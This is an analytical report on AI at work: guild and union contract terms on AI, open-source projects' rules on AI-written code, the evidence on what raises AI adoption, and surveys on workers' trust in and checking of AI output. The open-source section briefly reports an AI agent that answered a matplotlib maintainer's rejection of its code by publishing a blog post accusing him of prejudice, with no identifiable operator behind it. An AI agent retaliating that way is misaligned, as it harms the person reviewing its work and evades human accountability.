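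The guild depends on studios to be honest about where a draft came from, and on writers to report studios they suspect of lying. A studio that hid the origin of an AI draft could still save money by paying only a rewrite fee. The saving may be smaller now, because the 2026 contract introduced a higher minimum for writers hired to replace all or nearly all of a script, which is $57,500 on a high-budget film. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, the guild has also met individually with every major studio to discuss AI, as the 2023 contract requires.

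The new contract does less about training, and the guild cannot veto the licensing of scripts for it. According to the WGA's summary, studios must notify the guild if they license writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss the licence and any payment.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated more detailed terms. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) covers digital replicas, which copy a real actor, and "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like human actors but are not recognisable as anyone. Producers agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with a digital replica. Before using one, they must notify the union and bargain with it.

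If a producer breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the fee an actor would have earned. This is essential because the union may not discover every breach. Suppose a role would have paid $10,000 and the union discovers half of all breaches. If damages were limited to the fee, a producer who used a synthetic would pay $5,000 on average, less than the $10,000 for an actor. Damages would have to exceed $20,000 to remove that advantage, before counting the cost of making the synthetic.

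Other wording is weaker. An arbitrator may have to decide whether saving money counts as "significant additional value". Producers need an "articulable business reason" to ask an actor for a scan, but they do not have to volunteer it. Consent also protects unknown actors less than it protects stars. When members asked whether a producer could, under the 2023 contract, refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a digital replica, SAG-AFTRA replied that "the short answer is yes".

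Members ratified the contract in June 2026 with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). In exchange, they gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030, as RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) notes. AI can change a lot in four years, and the union will have to use bargaining and arbitration to respond to what new models can do.

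One of the union's best-known AI disputes concerned a video game, which comes under a different contract. AP's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over use of AI* describes a charge against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of Epic Games, for using AI to generate Darth Vader's voice in *Fortnite* without notifying the union or giving it a chance to bargain. The family of James Earl Jones, the character's original voice, had agreed to the use. The union was defending other actors who might have been paid to imitate him. The evidence was easy to find because millions of players could hear the voice, but it would be much harder to catch a studio that used AI to plan a scene or rework a plot.

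In Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA's staff, called collective bargaining the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI. He has an obvious interest in that view, but the contracts give the unions notice, access to arbitration and a claim for damages, protections that few office workers have. The contracts cover only people whose employers have signed them, and a freelance illustrator has no comparable contract.

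### Three open-source projects

Open-source projects cannot dismiss or fine volunteers, but they can refuse a contribution or exclude its author. They disagree about when to do so. The table compares Gentoo and Fedora, which are versions of the Linux operating system, and LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages.

| Project and date of rule | AI-written contributions | What contributors must do | What the project can do |
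|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo, April 2024 | Banned | Write the work without generative AI | Refuse the contribution |
| Fedora, October 2025 | Allowed with a label | Disclose when a significant part comes unchanged from an AI tool, and take responsibility for it | Refuse it, or refer a suspected breach to the project's council |
| LLVM, January 2026 | Allowed if a person is in charge | Read and understand everything before asking for a review, answer questions about it, and note substantial AI content | Ask for changes, then involve moderators, who can lock the discussion |

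Gentoo's elected council cited copyright, quality and ethics as its reasons for banning AI-written code. Michał Górny, who proposed the ban, accepted that maintainers would struggle to detect it. He told other developers that the main aim was to make clear what was acceptable and to ask contributors to respect that.

Expert reviewers can accept AI-written code without noticing. In 2025 Sasha Levin, an experienced maintainer of the Linux kernel, revealed that an AI model had written all of a patch that the kernel project had accepted under his name. He had reviewed and tested the code himself, but the other reviewers had not known where it came from, and no rule at the time required him to tell them.

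LLVM's maintainers worry less about where code comes from than about the time it takes to review. Under their policy, a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time people spend reviewing it. Many of the AI-generated bug reports sent to curl would have failed that test. The maintainers also bar AI agents from posting without a person's approval, and ask people not to use AI on the simple tasks set aside for beginners. This last rule protects the kind of practice that junior artists in the games industry are at risk of losing.

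A rule that holds a person responsible assumes that maintainers can identify that person. The retracted Ars Technica article was about an incident at matplotlib, a charting library that Scott Shambaugh helps maintain. Shambaugh closed a code proposal from an AI agent because the project wanted a human contributor who understood the change. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh did not know who was running the agent, so he could not hold anyone responsible.

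### Bans or permissive rules?

A ban is easy to understand. Contributors do not have to decide whether AI wrote a "significant part" of their work, and maintainers can turn down a suspicious proposal without taking the time to prove that it is bad. Some reasons for a ban are unrelated to quality. Many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, which is hard to do in good conscience for code from a model trained on other people's work. Writers and artists who value human authorship can use a ban to protect a place where everyone has agreed to do the work themselves.

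But a ban that nobody can enforce mostly burdens honest people. Careful programmers either don't contribute to Gentoo or work without their usual tools, while careless ones submit AI code without disclosing it. The project may also lose good fixes, much as curl would miss real flaws if Stenberg ignored AI-assisted reports. As models improve, this loss grows and AI-written code becomes harder to recognise.

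Under permissive rules, people can disclose that they used AI without admitting to breaking a rule, though others may still trust them somewhat less. Maintainers can also ask contributors to explain a change, which tests whether they have met their main duty. But someone has to ask, which is easier for a company with paid reviewers than for a group of volunteers, and contributors can have an AI model write their answers.

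Whether it is better to ban a use of AI or to allow it and check the output depends on where the harm comes from. If a lawyer puts a client's secrets into a public chatbot, or a studio copies an actor's face without consent, the use itself does the harm, so a later check would come too late. If the danger is faulty code, a reviewer can test the code whether a person or an AI wrote it, so a ban adds little unless the project is short of reviewers.

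## Do open communication, guidelines and training raise adoption?

The most quoted figures on how to raise AI adoption come from Google's DORA programme. In *Helping developers adopt generative AI*, Villalba, DeBellis and Harvey estimated that teams use AI 11.4% more when their organisation is open about its plans for the technology, 125% more when it addresses developers' worries, 131% more when it gives them work time to learn, and 451% more when it has an acceptable-use policy.

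DORA's figure of a 451% increase comes from a single survey, which cannot show whether a policy caused the increase. The experiments on related measures have found smaller effects or none.

### Where the 451% comes from

DORA collected 1,000 responses from developers and people in similar jobs. They estimated what percentage of their team's work AI had supported over the past three months, and rated how far they agreed with statements about their employer, on a scale such as 1 to 7. The researchers then used a regression, a model that predicts one quantity from several others at once. In outline, it was:

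share of work = *a* + *b*₁ × (rating of measure 1) + *b*₂ × (rating of measure 2) + … + controls

Each *b* is how many percentage points the share rises when the rating goes up one step and everything else in the model stays the same. The model controlled for the organisation's size and industry and how many months the respondent had used AI. The Bayesian regression produced a range of plausible values for each *b*, some more likely than others. The researchers used these ranges to simulate 4,000 comparisons between a team whose employer had not adopted a measure at all and one whose employer had adopted it thoroughly.

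The published percentages are relative increases, so a 451% increase means 5.51 times as much. A team that starts with AI supporting 10% of its work would end at about 55%. The starting share cannot exceed about 18% (100 divided by 5.51), because the final share cannot exceed 100%. The table shows the same calculation for the other measures, including active encouragement, for which DORA estimated a 27% increase.

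| What the employer does | Estimated increase | Result if AI supported 10% of work before | Highest possible starting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares its AI plans openly | 11.4% | 11.1% | 90% |
| Encourages developers to use AI | 27% | 12.7% | 79% |
| Addresses worries about AI | 125% | 22.5% | 44% |
| Gives work time to learn | 131% | 23.1% | 43% |
| Has an acceptable-use policy | 451% | 55.1% | 18% |

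Villalba and colleagues give neither the starting share nor a numerical range for any of these estimates. They also compare the two ends of the scale, and few employers will move from one end to the other. The model assumes that each step has the same effect, so a team that starts at 10% would gain about 7.5 points for each step on a seven-point scale, rather than the full 45. Even if the model is right about the cause, a company that makes a rough policy somewhat clearer should expect a gain closer to 7.5 points.

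High AI use may well lead companies to write policies, rather than the reverse. A company whose developers already use AI for half of their work has an urgent reason to write a policy, while a company where hardly anyone uses it can wait. Heavy users are also more likely to know that a policy exists, since a developer who never uses AI has little reason to find out. If she wrongly answers that there is no policy, her team's low use is attributed to the lack of one, which makes policies look more effective than they are.

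The twelve measures compared in DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) also include two that are nearly the same: having clear AI policies, and having policies on when and where to use AI. An acceptable-use policy is largely a statement of when and where people may use AI. Clear policies had a much larger estimated effect than any other measure, while the effect of policies on when and where was very uncertain. The model estimates the effect of clear policies by comparing employers with the same ratings on everything else, including policies on when and where. Probably few employers score high on one and low on the other, so the estimate could change a great deal if DORA dropped one of the two from the list.

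Villalba and colleagues explain the uncertainty differently, suggesting that the effect depends on the content of the rules. They accept that guidelines may reduce adoption for a while, since a rule on where to use AI can mean using it less, and add that this could be a sign of good judgement.

Google sells AI tools to developers, so it gains if companies take steps that increase the use of these tools. However, the researchers published results that are unlikely to help Google sell them. They found that compulsory training slightly increased adoption but advised against it, because they think people need to believe in the technology to keep using it.

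### Telling workers how much time they could save

DORA's advice on open communication assumes that people will use AI more once they understand what it is for. Humlum and Vestergaard tested part of that assumption in a Danish experiment, reported in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed about 18,000 people in 11 occupations, such as accounting, teaching and software development, where ChatGPT can save time on some tasks. They showed a random selection of these workers experts' assessments of how much time ChatGPT could save on tasks in their own jobs.

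People who saw the assessments changed their beliefs about the time savings, and the change was still there two weeks later. But during those two weeks they used ChatGPT no more than people who hadn't seen them, and their stated intention to use it barely changed.

Even without the experts' assessments, many workers thought ChatGPT would save them time but did not plan to use it. Of those who believed it could halve the time a task took, only about 23% intended to use it for that task within two weeks. Among people who had never used ChatGPT, the share was 3.3%.

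When Humlum and Vestergaard asked such workers why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% said they were afraid of becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. DORA's estimate for addressing worries therefore looks high, because calming a fear that holds back so few workers could not more than double the number of users. The two results are not strictly comparable, because DORA surveyed developers about the share of their work that AI supports. Danish customer service staff did avoid ChatGPT because of such fears. People may also find it easier to say in a survey that they need training than that they are afraid.

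Some workers who said they needed training were probably reluctant to try something new. Workers who had tried ChatGPT were 28% less likely to say they needed training, although 13% of people who had used it and thought it could halve their working time still said they needed training first.

Among workers who expected large time savings, 82% of financial advisers reported some barrier to using ChatGPT, compared with 35% of software developers. Financial advisers handle sensitive information, and their employers were more likely to restrict the tool. Estimates based on developers, like DORA's, may therefore be a poor guide to what would work in a bank.

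The experiment tested persuasion in workplaces where other barriers remained, and two weeks is a short time to change a habit. Employers can also tell staff about more than time savings. For example, a manager can lift a restriction that an expert's estimate would leave in place by announcing that staff may now use ChatGPT for client letters.

Trying the tool had a larger effect than hearing about it. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang randomly gave some of 453 university-educated professionals ChatGPT for writing tasks. Two weeks later, these people were twice as likely as the others to use ChatGPT in their real jobs, and after two months they were still 1.6 times as likely. The study appeared in 2023, when many professionals had never used a chatbot, so a first trial would probably have less effect today, though it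 could still matter for people who have not had one.

### Danish workplaces that do more

A year after their first survey, Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in the same 11 occupations whether their employers encouraged the use of AI chatbots, provided their own chatbot or offered training. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) reports the answers of about 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces, collected in late 2024. Where employers did none of these things, about 41% of workers had used an AI chatbot at work at least once. The share was 57% where the employer provided only its own chatbot, 69% where it provided only training, and 76% where it only encouraged use. Where employers did all three, it was 93%.

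The share of workers who used a chatbot every day was much lower throughout, at 7% where employers did nothing, 18% where they only encouraged use and 28% where they did all three.

The size of the reported effect also depends on the measure. Having all three initiatives rather than none is associated with 127% more people who have ever used a chatbot and 300% more daily users. In percentage points, however, the gap is 52 for ever having used a chatbot and only 21 for daily use. DORA's 451% is harder to interpret than either increase because it comes without a starting level.

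Humlum and Vestergaard call their comparison descriptive because the initiatives were not randomly assigned. An employer may encourage AI because its staff are already enthusiastic, and enthusiastic people may choose to work there. They compared workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, and found the same pattern after accounting for the firm's age, size and productivity and for each worker's tasks. Firms' observable characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations, which means that many similar firms took different approaches. This eases the concern that firms encouraging AI were different to begin with, but the records would not show differences such as a manager's enthusiasm for technology.

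Heavy users may notice their employer's policies more, which would make the policies look more effective than they are. The Danish study handles this problem better than DORA's does. Humlum and Vestergaard replaced each worker's own report of the employer's initiatives with coworkers' reports and found similar results.

Encouragement requires almost no spending, yet it was the single initiative with the highest use. One reason may be that it tells workers they are allowed to use chatbots. In these occupations, 43% of workers said their employer explicitly encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and about 6% said it prohibited them. Most of the rest presumably had no clear rule, and careful workers may hold off on using chatbots until they have one.

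Workers who received training or a company chatbot without encouragement reported smaller benefits from using AI. The researchers suggest that employers often intended these initiatives to prevent misuse. A course on data protection and a workshop on drafting reports both count as training in a survey, but only the workshop is likely to help people work faster.

By 2025, such measures could create few new users among software professionals. DORA's later survey found that 90% already used AI at work (Google Cloud, 2025), so the number of users could rise by at most 11%. Adoption could rise further among other workers. In a survey reported by Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 37% of employed Americans said their workplace did not offer AI tools, and another 11% said their employer prohibited them. About 38% said that training in AI tools was important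 to them.

### Experiments on training

Ten minutes of training can increase AI use, at least in an exam. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam on spotting legal issues with no AI, with optional access to a large language model, or with the same access after about ten minutes of training. Training raised use from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access, or about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve grades.

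Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training helped mainly by persuading more students to use the model, rather than by making existing users more skilful. It is hard to believe that this was the whole explanation. If only the extra 15% of students who used the model because of the training benefited, each would have had to gain about 1.8 grade points (0.27 divided by 0.15), or nearly two full letter grades. If all the model's users in the trained group benefited, the gain would be a more believable 0.66 points each. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise. With about 55 students in each group, the difference in use is about eight people.

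Nearly six in ten trained students still chose not to use the model, although it was available and the exam rules allowed it. A longer course might have convinced more of them. They may also have judged that they would do better without it, and untrained students' results suggest that this was reasonable.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. It compared two ways of teaching employees who already had the AI assistant Copilot. The 388 participants had signed up for a day of AI training. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot. In the morning, pairs of employees used Copilot however they liked to write a plan together, then each person had a standard lesson on its features and completed a second task alone. In the afternoon, other pairs had to discuss the plan in a video call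 and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. Their lesson presented AI as a "thought partner" to question and correct.

Pairs who had to follow the compulsory procedure were much less likely to produce a document, and the documents they did produce were worse. Of the 165 people in that group whom the researchers could classify, 77 could not meet their partner online and only 37 used Copilot with their partner as intended. The lesson on partnership was associated with better individual work, but only among the best documents.

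Farach and colleagues point out serious weaknesses in their study's design. One group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so tiredness could account for some of the difference. An AI model graded the documents, and its scores were sensitive to length. The results are therefore weak evidence for either kind of lesson. The trouble with the procedure is still plausible, because a rule about how to use AI only works if people can follow it with the software and time they have.

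### A company that made AI compulsory

Some employers go further and require staff to use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical device maker that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined them about 2% of monthly pay if they kept missing it.

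The order brought in many new users. In April, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May. Including earlier users, about 55% had now tried it, so a large minority apparently still had not after two months under the order.

The researchers could read every query and found that 31% were either exact repeats of the employee's earlier queries or unrelated to work. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of the month as the deadline approached. The launch would have looked successful to managers who checked only the total number of queries.

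Three months later, headquarters cut the target to 100 because employees had complained that 200 took too much time. It announced the change in an ambiguous memo, and 19 branches switched in July while 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. This allowed Gong and colleagues to compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month. Repeated or irrelevant queries made up about 90% of the reduction, and the number of useful queries hardly changed.

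Sales staff in branches with the lower target also sold 7% more. Before the change, their sales had followed a similar trend to other branches' sales, which supports the view that the lower target helped. But the branches did not switch at random, and those whose managers promptly read and acted on a vague memo may also be better run in other ways.

Gong and colleagues' results weaken any claim about adoption that rests on counting use. An employee who types the same question 40 times on the last day of the month counts as an adopter by the company's measure, but relies on none of the assistant's answers. DORA's question about the share of work that AI supports is a better measure of reliance, although it depends on respondents' own estimates.

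### Bans and permission

Surveys of employers cannot easily show a rule's effect, because employers choose rules to suit their staff. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) avoided this problem by surveying 595 students at a leading business school in Norway between November 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned the students to imagine that their course either allowed or banned generative AI.

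| Share who intended to use AI | AI allowed | AI banned | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% | About 21 |
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% | About 37 |

The ban reduced intended use, but two thirds of the men would have ignored it. The gap between men and women was small when AI was allowed and grew to 21 points when it was banned. Women with the highest admission grades were especially likely to obey. In a separate experiment by Carvajal and colleagues, 1,143 Norwegian managers rated top female candidates for an entry-level job 7.6% higher if they had generative AI skills. A ban that only some students obey could therefore put those students at a disadvantage when they later apply for jobs.

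These students described what they would do in an imagined course, and some may have been unwilling to admit they would break a rule. If so, real bans have even less effect. Carvajal and colleagues also compared explicit permission with an explicit ban. Many employers have no policy, and the experiment cannot show whether permission increases use when people were previously unsure.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) studied students at Middlebury College in the United States, where more than 80% of students used AI by then. Students said they would use it less under stricter policies. But the study also found gaps in what they knew about the college's rules and resources, which could limit the effect of any policy.

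He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined whether journals' rules affect how much researchers use AI to write. They compared 5,114 leading journals, about 70% of which had an AI policy in January 2025, and estimated the amount of AI-written text in more than 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount rose sharply from 2023, at much the same rate in journals with and without policies.

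This does not show that bans fail, because only 27 of the journals prohibited authors from using AI, while 3,556 allowed it and required disclosure. Nearly all of those 3,556 accepted help with writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect their authors to use AI less. Their authors did not take it up faster either, though a clear policy might have encouraged cautious people by giving them permission. But authors often write a paper before choosing a journal, and may read its policy only when submitting. Employees work under their employer's rules every day, so a workplace policy has more opportunity to change what they do.

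The rules did not produce much disclosure. In the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found only 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate was rising, but in early 2025 about 40 papers still showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. About two thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with policies, and those journals published about the same share of all the papers. On these numbers, authors were no more likely to disclose when the journal required it.

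He and Bu did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, which is the main weakness of their comparison. Some journals they counted as having a policy may have had none when many of the papers appeared, and papers often take months to publish. Nearly 800 more journals had added a disclosure rule by October 2025. A fairer test would compare each journal before and after its rule took effect. Their method also could not distinguish text that AI had polished from text it had written.

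### Do these measures raise trust?

Most of these researchers measured use but not trust. The clearest test of both comes from *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024), which combined a randomised trial at a large multinational software company with surveys and a three-week diary study. Developers who used AI coding tools regularly came to find them more useful and enjoyable, but their views on whether AI-generated code was trustworthy did not change.

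One would expect this if the developers learned where the tools helped and kept checking the code. It suggests that familiarity alone does not make people trust AI, at least over a few weeks. The tools of 2024 made more mistakes than current ones, so developers who start today might reach a different view.

At Gap, employees in the afternoon group became more positive about AI during the day than those in the morning group. Analysis by Farach and colleagues suggests that the afternoon employees were probably recovering from a bad experience, rather than responding to the lesson on partnership. Their beliefs were first measured after the pair task, when many of them had just struggled with a procedure that did not work. An employer that surveys staff before and after a course could similarly misjudge the course's effect if anything unusual happened shortly before the first survey.

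Storer and colleagues report that employees who thought their organisation was more transparent about its use of generative AI also trusted the technology more. An honest explanation of the rules could reassure people, but employees who like their employer may also rate both its openness and its tools more highly. The link between confidence in institutions and trust in AI in the Melbourne and KPMG study is ambiguous in the same way.

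Developers also seemed to trust AI more when they thought their organisation had rigorous code review and automated testing. Good tests may show developers that the AI's code usually works, which would be a reason to trust the tool. Or developers may trust the tests to catch most errors before customers see them, and so need to trust the AI less. A company could make its software safer by investing in testing, whether or not its staff came to trust AI more.

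Storer and colleagues also found that developers trusted the tools more when they could decide how much the AI intervened and on which tasks. This fits the older experiments in which people were more willing to use a statistical forecast if they could adjust it, and it is a further argument against usage quotas.

Employers also need staff to believe them. The workers Almog observed avoided the AI despite his assurances. If a manager announces that using AI will not harm anyone's career, staff may still avoid it until they have seen a few people who use it get promoted.

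### Trials without results so far, and the evidence by strength

*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a much larger registered trial of training, with about 10,000 employees of one of Europe's largest banks. The investigators include staff of the Spanish bank BBVA and of OpenAI, whose tools the employees use. They planned to randomly assign employees to short training sessions, emails that encourage use and share examples, both, or neither. The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. The investigators also planned to check whether any increase lasts into the second month.

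The trial was due to end on 31 October 2026, and no results appear to be public yet. The employees have no quota to fill, so they have less reason to send pointless messages than the medical-device company's staff did. Even if they send more messages, that would not prove that their work got better. Alfaro's team will ask about attitudes to AI only in a voluntary survey at the end, and treats the answers as exploratory.

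Two more registered trials, *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026) and *Making Workers AI Ready* (2026), concern training at a global bank and behavioural measures to increase adoption. None of the three appears to test an acceptable-use policy, the measure with DORA's largest estimate. A company with many branches could test one cheaply by publishing the policy first in a randomly chosen half of them. It could then use its software logs to compare how much the two groups use the tools, and ask both how much they trust them.

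The table ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest: randomised experiments on real behaviour, experiments on intentions, comparisons of non-randomised groups, and DORA's single survey.

| Measure | Best evidence | Use | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling workers how much time AI saves | Large randomised experiment | No change within two weeks | Not measured, though beliefs about time savings changed |
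| Letting people use the tool | Randomised experiments, one on later use and one on attitudes | Twice as likely to use it two weeks later | No change |
| Short training | Small randomised experiment with students | Rose from 26% to 41% | Not measured there; the change at Gap probably had another cause |
| Permission instead of a ban | Randomised experiment with imagined rules | Higher intended use, especially among women | Not measured |
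| Compulsory use | Before-and-after figures, and branches that changed the target at different times | Many new users, but 31% of queries repeated or irrelevant | Not measured |
| Encouragement, company tools and training together | Survey of 25,000 workers | 93% had used AI, against 41% with no initiative | Not measured |
| Disclosure rules at journals | Comparison of 5,114 journals, without the dates of their policies | No difference in growth | Not measured |
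| Acceptable-use policy | Survey of 1,000 developers | Estimated 451% higher | Not measured directly |
| Work time to learn | The same survey | Estimated 131% higher | Not measured |
| Addressing worries | The same survey | Estimated 125% higher | Not measured |
| Openness about AI plans | The same survey for use, and a separate one for trust | Estimated 11.4% higher | Higher among employees who see their employer as transparent |

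## Is more trust the right goal?

Employers can increase AI use without increasing trust. As AI spread through workplaces between 2022 and 2024, employees' trust in it for work clearly fell in ten of the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both years. In Brazil it fell from 77% to 56%. More trust could even do harm if it leads people to stop checking a tool that still makes mistakes.

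### Why do people use tools they distrust?

Some people use AI because their employer makes them. The Chinese medical device maker gained many users by fining staff who missed its quota. But an order to use the company's assistant doesn't explain why employees also bring in their own AI tools. In early 2026, the research firm Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. Of those whose employer provided AI tools, 88% also used personal ones for work, according to Dynamic Business.

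Others may be afraid of falling behind. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a report by SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, 45% of entry-level and early-career workers felt pressure to use it. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that some workers make a show of using AI even when it slows them down.

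People may also simply find the tools useful. HCAMag's *Workers Are Using A.I. They Don't Trust* reports a survey in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, while more than a quarter of employed adults used AI for work projects. Someone who trusts AI some of the time can sensibly use it for drafts that she checks, although HCAMag calls the combination of low trust and use uncomfortable.

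These explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if trust fell further.

| Main reason for using AI | If trust fell further | What would reduce use |
|---|---|---|
| The employer requires it | Recorded use would hold up, with more pointless queries | The employer drops the requirement |
| Fear of falling behind | Use would hold up, with more showing off | Signs that colleagues are giving AI up |
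| It saves time | People would check more, and stop using AI where checking is slow | Errors that cost more time than the tool saves |

Fear or usefulness explains the Gartner result better than orders do. Gillespie and colleagues also modelled how often employees use AI, and trust had a coefficient of only .05 after controlling for other factors. Knowledge of AI and confidence in using it had the largest coefficient (.46), followed by the employer's support for AI (.23). Performance benefits had a coefficient of just .09, which seems to count against usefulness as an explanation. However, that question was about AI's effects on the whole workplace, and a person can save an hour a day with a chatbot without seeing any change in her company. If the model is right, a further fall in trust would hardly reduce use.

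### How often do people skip the check?

In a second model, Gillespie and colleagues predicted how critically employees engage with AI, such as whether they verify its output or consider its limitations. Trust had a coefficient of −.24 in this model. Employees who trusted AI more used it about as often as otherwise similar colleagues but questioned it less. That may be reasonable for people who checked a tool many times and found it reliable, but the survey could not distinguish them from people who never checked.

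The survey's best-known figures on this subject are less alarming than they sound. It found that 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, but this includes 24% who did so "rarely". It also found that 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI, including 25% who said this happened rarely. The survey didn't measure how many mistakes the same people made without AI. Some of the unchecked output was presumably unimportant, so relying on it carried little risk.

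Surveys differ widely on how often people check AI output. Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, reports that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. In a survey by Resume Now, a company that helps people write job applications, 40% said they reviewed AI output every time and 25% most of the time. Onrec reports that 99% of 1,000 British decision-makers spent at least some time each week checking AI output.

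Much of the disagreement between the surveys probably comes from differences in their questions. A lawyer who looks up every citation but sends AI-drafted emails unread would count as someone who checks AI output in the British survey, and as someone who has relied on it without evaluating it in Gillespie and colleagues' survey. People may also claim to check more than they do. A company could learn more from its own records, for example by measuring how long staff keep a document open before forwarding it.

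Even conscientious people find it hard to know how much checking is enough. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when they have finished writing something. But someone checking a draft does not know whether it contains an error or what one would look like, so she has no obvious point at which to stop.

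### Hidden use

People who hide their use of AI also make it harder for others to know what to check. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* states that 57% of employees hide their use of AI and present AI-generated work as their own. But in the full report by Gillespie and colleagues, that figure includes anyone who had done either of these things, even rarely.

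Hidden use may be declining. Fortune (2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 American workers by WalkMe, a company that sells software to help staff use other software. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Workers may have become more honest, or they may now consider an AI-drafted report their own work.

Rules alone do not seem to bring AI use into the open. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether people had broken their employer's rules on AI or put sensitive or copyrighted material into public tools. Such behaviour was most common where the employer banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). This does not show that policies cause misuse, because employers may write rules after staff have leaked data, and staff without a policy have no AI rules to break. But the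 67% shows that many people ignore bans, and they have a strong reason to hide it.

### Executives who trust AI over themselves

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI in their jobs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees who managed nobody. The sample included 503 executives, so their figure has a margin of error of about four points. The difference between executives and managers could therefore be chance, but the gap between both groups and other employees is far too large to be.

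Trusting AI over oneself is sometimes right. The freelancers in Almog's picture-sorting experiment would have been right more often if they had accepted every recommendation. An executive who often underestimates how long projects take might also be right to prefer an AI model's estimate. Charter did not test how good anyone's judgement was, and Peck notes that it did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions.

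Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks the gap comes from the different work each group does. Leaders mostly want summaries and general answers, which AI handles well, while their staff deal with details, where its failures show. If so, executives trust AI more partly because they see fewer of its mistakes, which is a poor reason for trust. They may also have an interest in believing in tools they chose to buy. In the same survey, 85% of executives were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's effect on their organisation, compared with 56% of employees.

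In Batchelder (2026), *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, 81% of executives said they usually or always fact-checked AI output, against 71% of workers. But executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Elliott attributes this to executives being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. Executives who use answers they doubt are relying on AI without trusting it, so making them more sceptical would not solve the problem. Holding them responsible for the results would help more.

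Young people were warier, though older people often accuse them of trusting AI too much. Batchelder cites a Gallup survey of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, in which 69% of those with jobs trusted work done without AI more than AI-assisted work. Of all respondents, 51% used generative AI at least weekly.

### Does knowing more about AI raise or lower trust?

Training is an obvious remedy for misplaced trust, but it is unclear whether understanding AI makes people more or less eager to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Six of the studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions rather than self-ratings.

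In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Ratings were on average 0.05 points lower for each additional correct answer on the test, or half a point lower for every ten.

Tully and colleagues attribute the difference to a sense of magic. Someone who does not know how a language model works may be awed that it can write a love poem, while someone who does will see a program predicting words. In a study of 1,006 Americans, people with lower scores were more likely to see AI as magical, which helped explain their greater preference for it. In another study, low scorers thought AI was less capable and feared it more than high scorers did, so their preference did not come from a belief that it performed better.

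The type of task also mattered. People who knew less about AI were keener to hand over tasks that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while people who knew more were keener to hand over tasks such as checking facts and sources.

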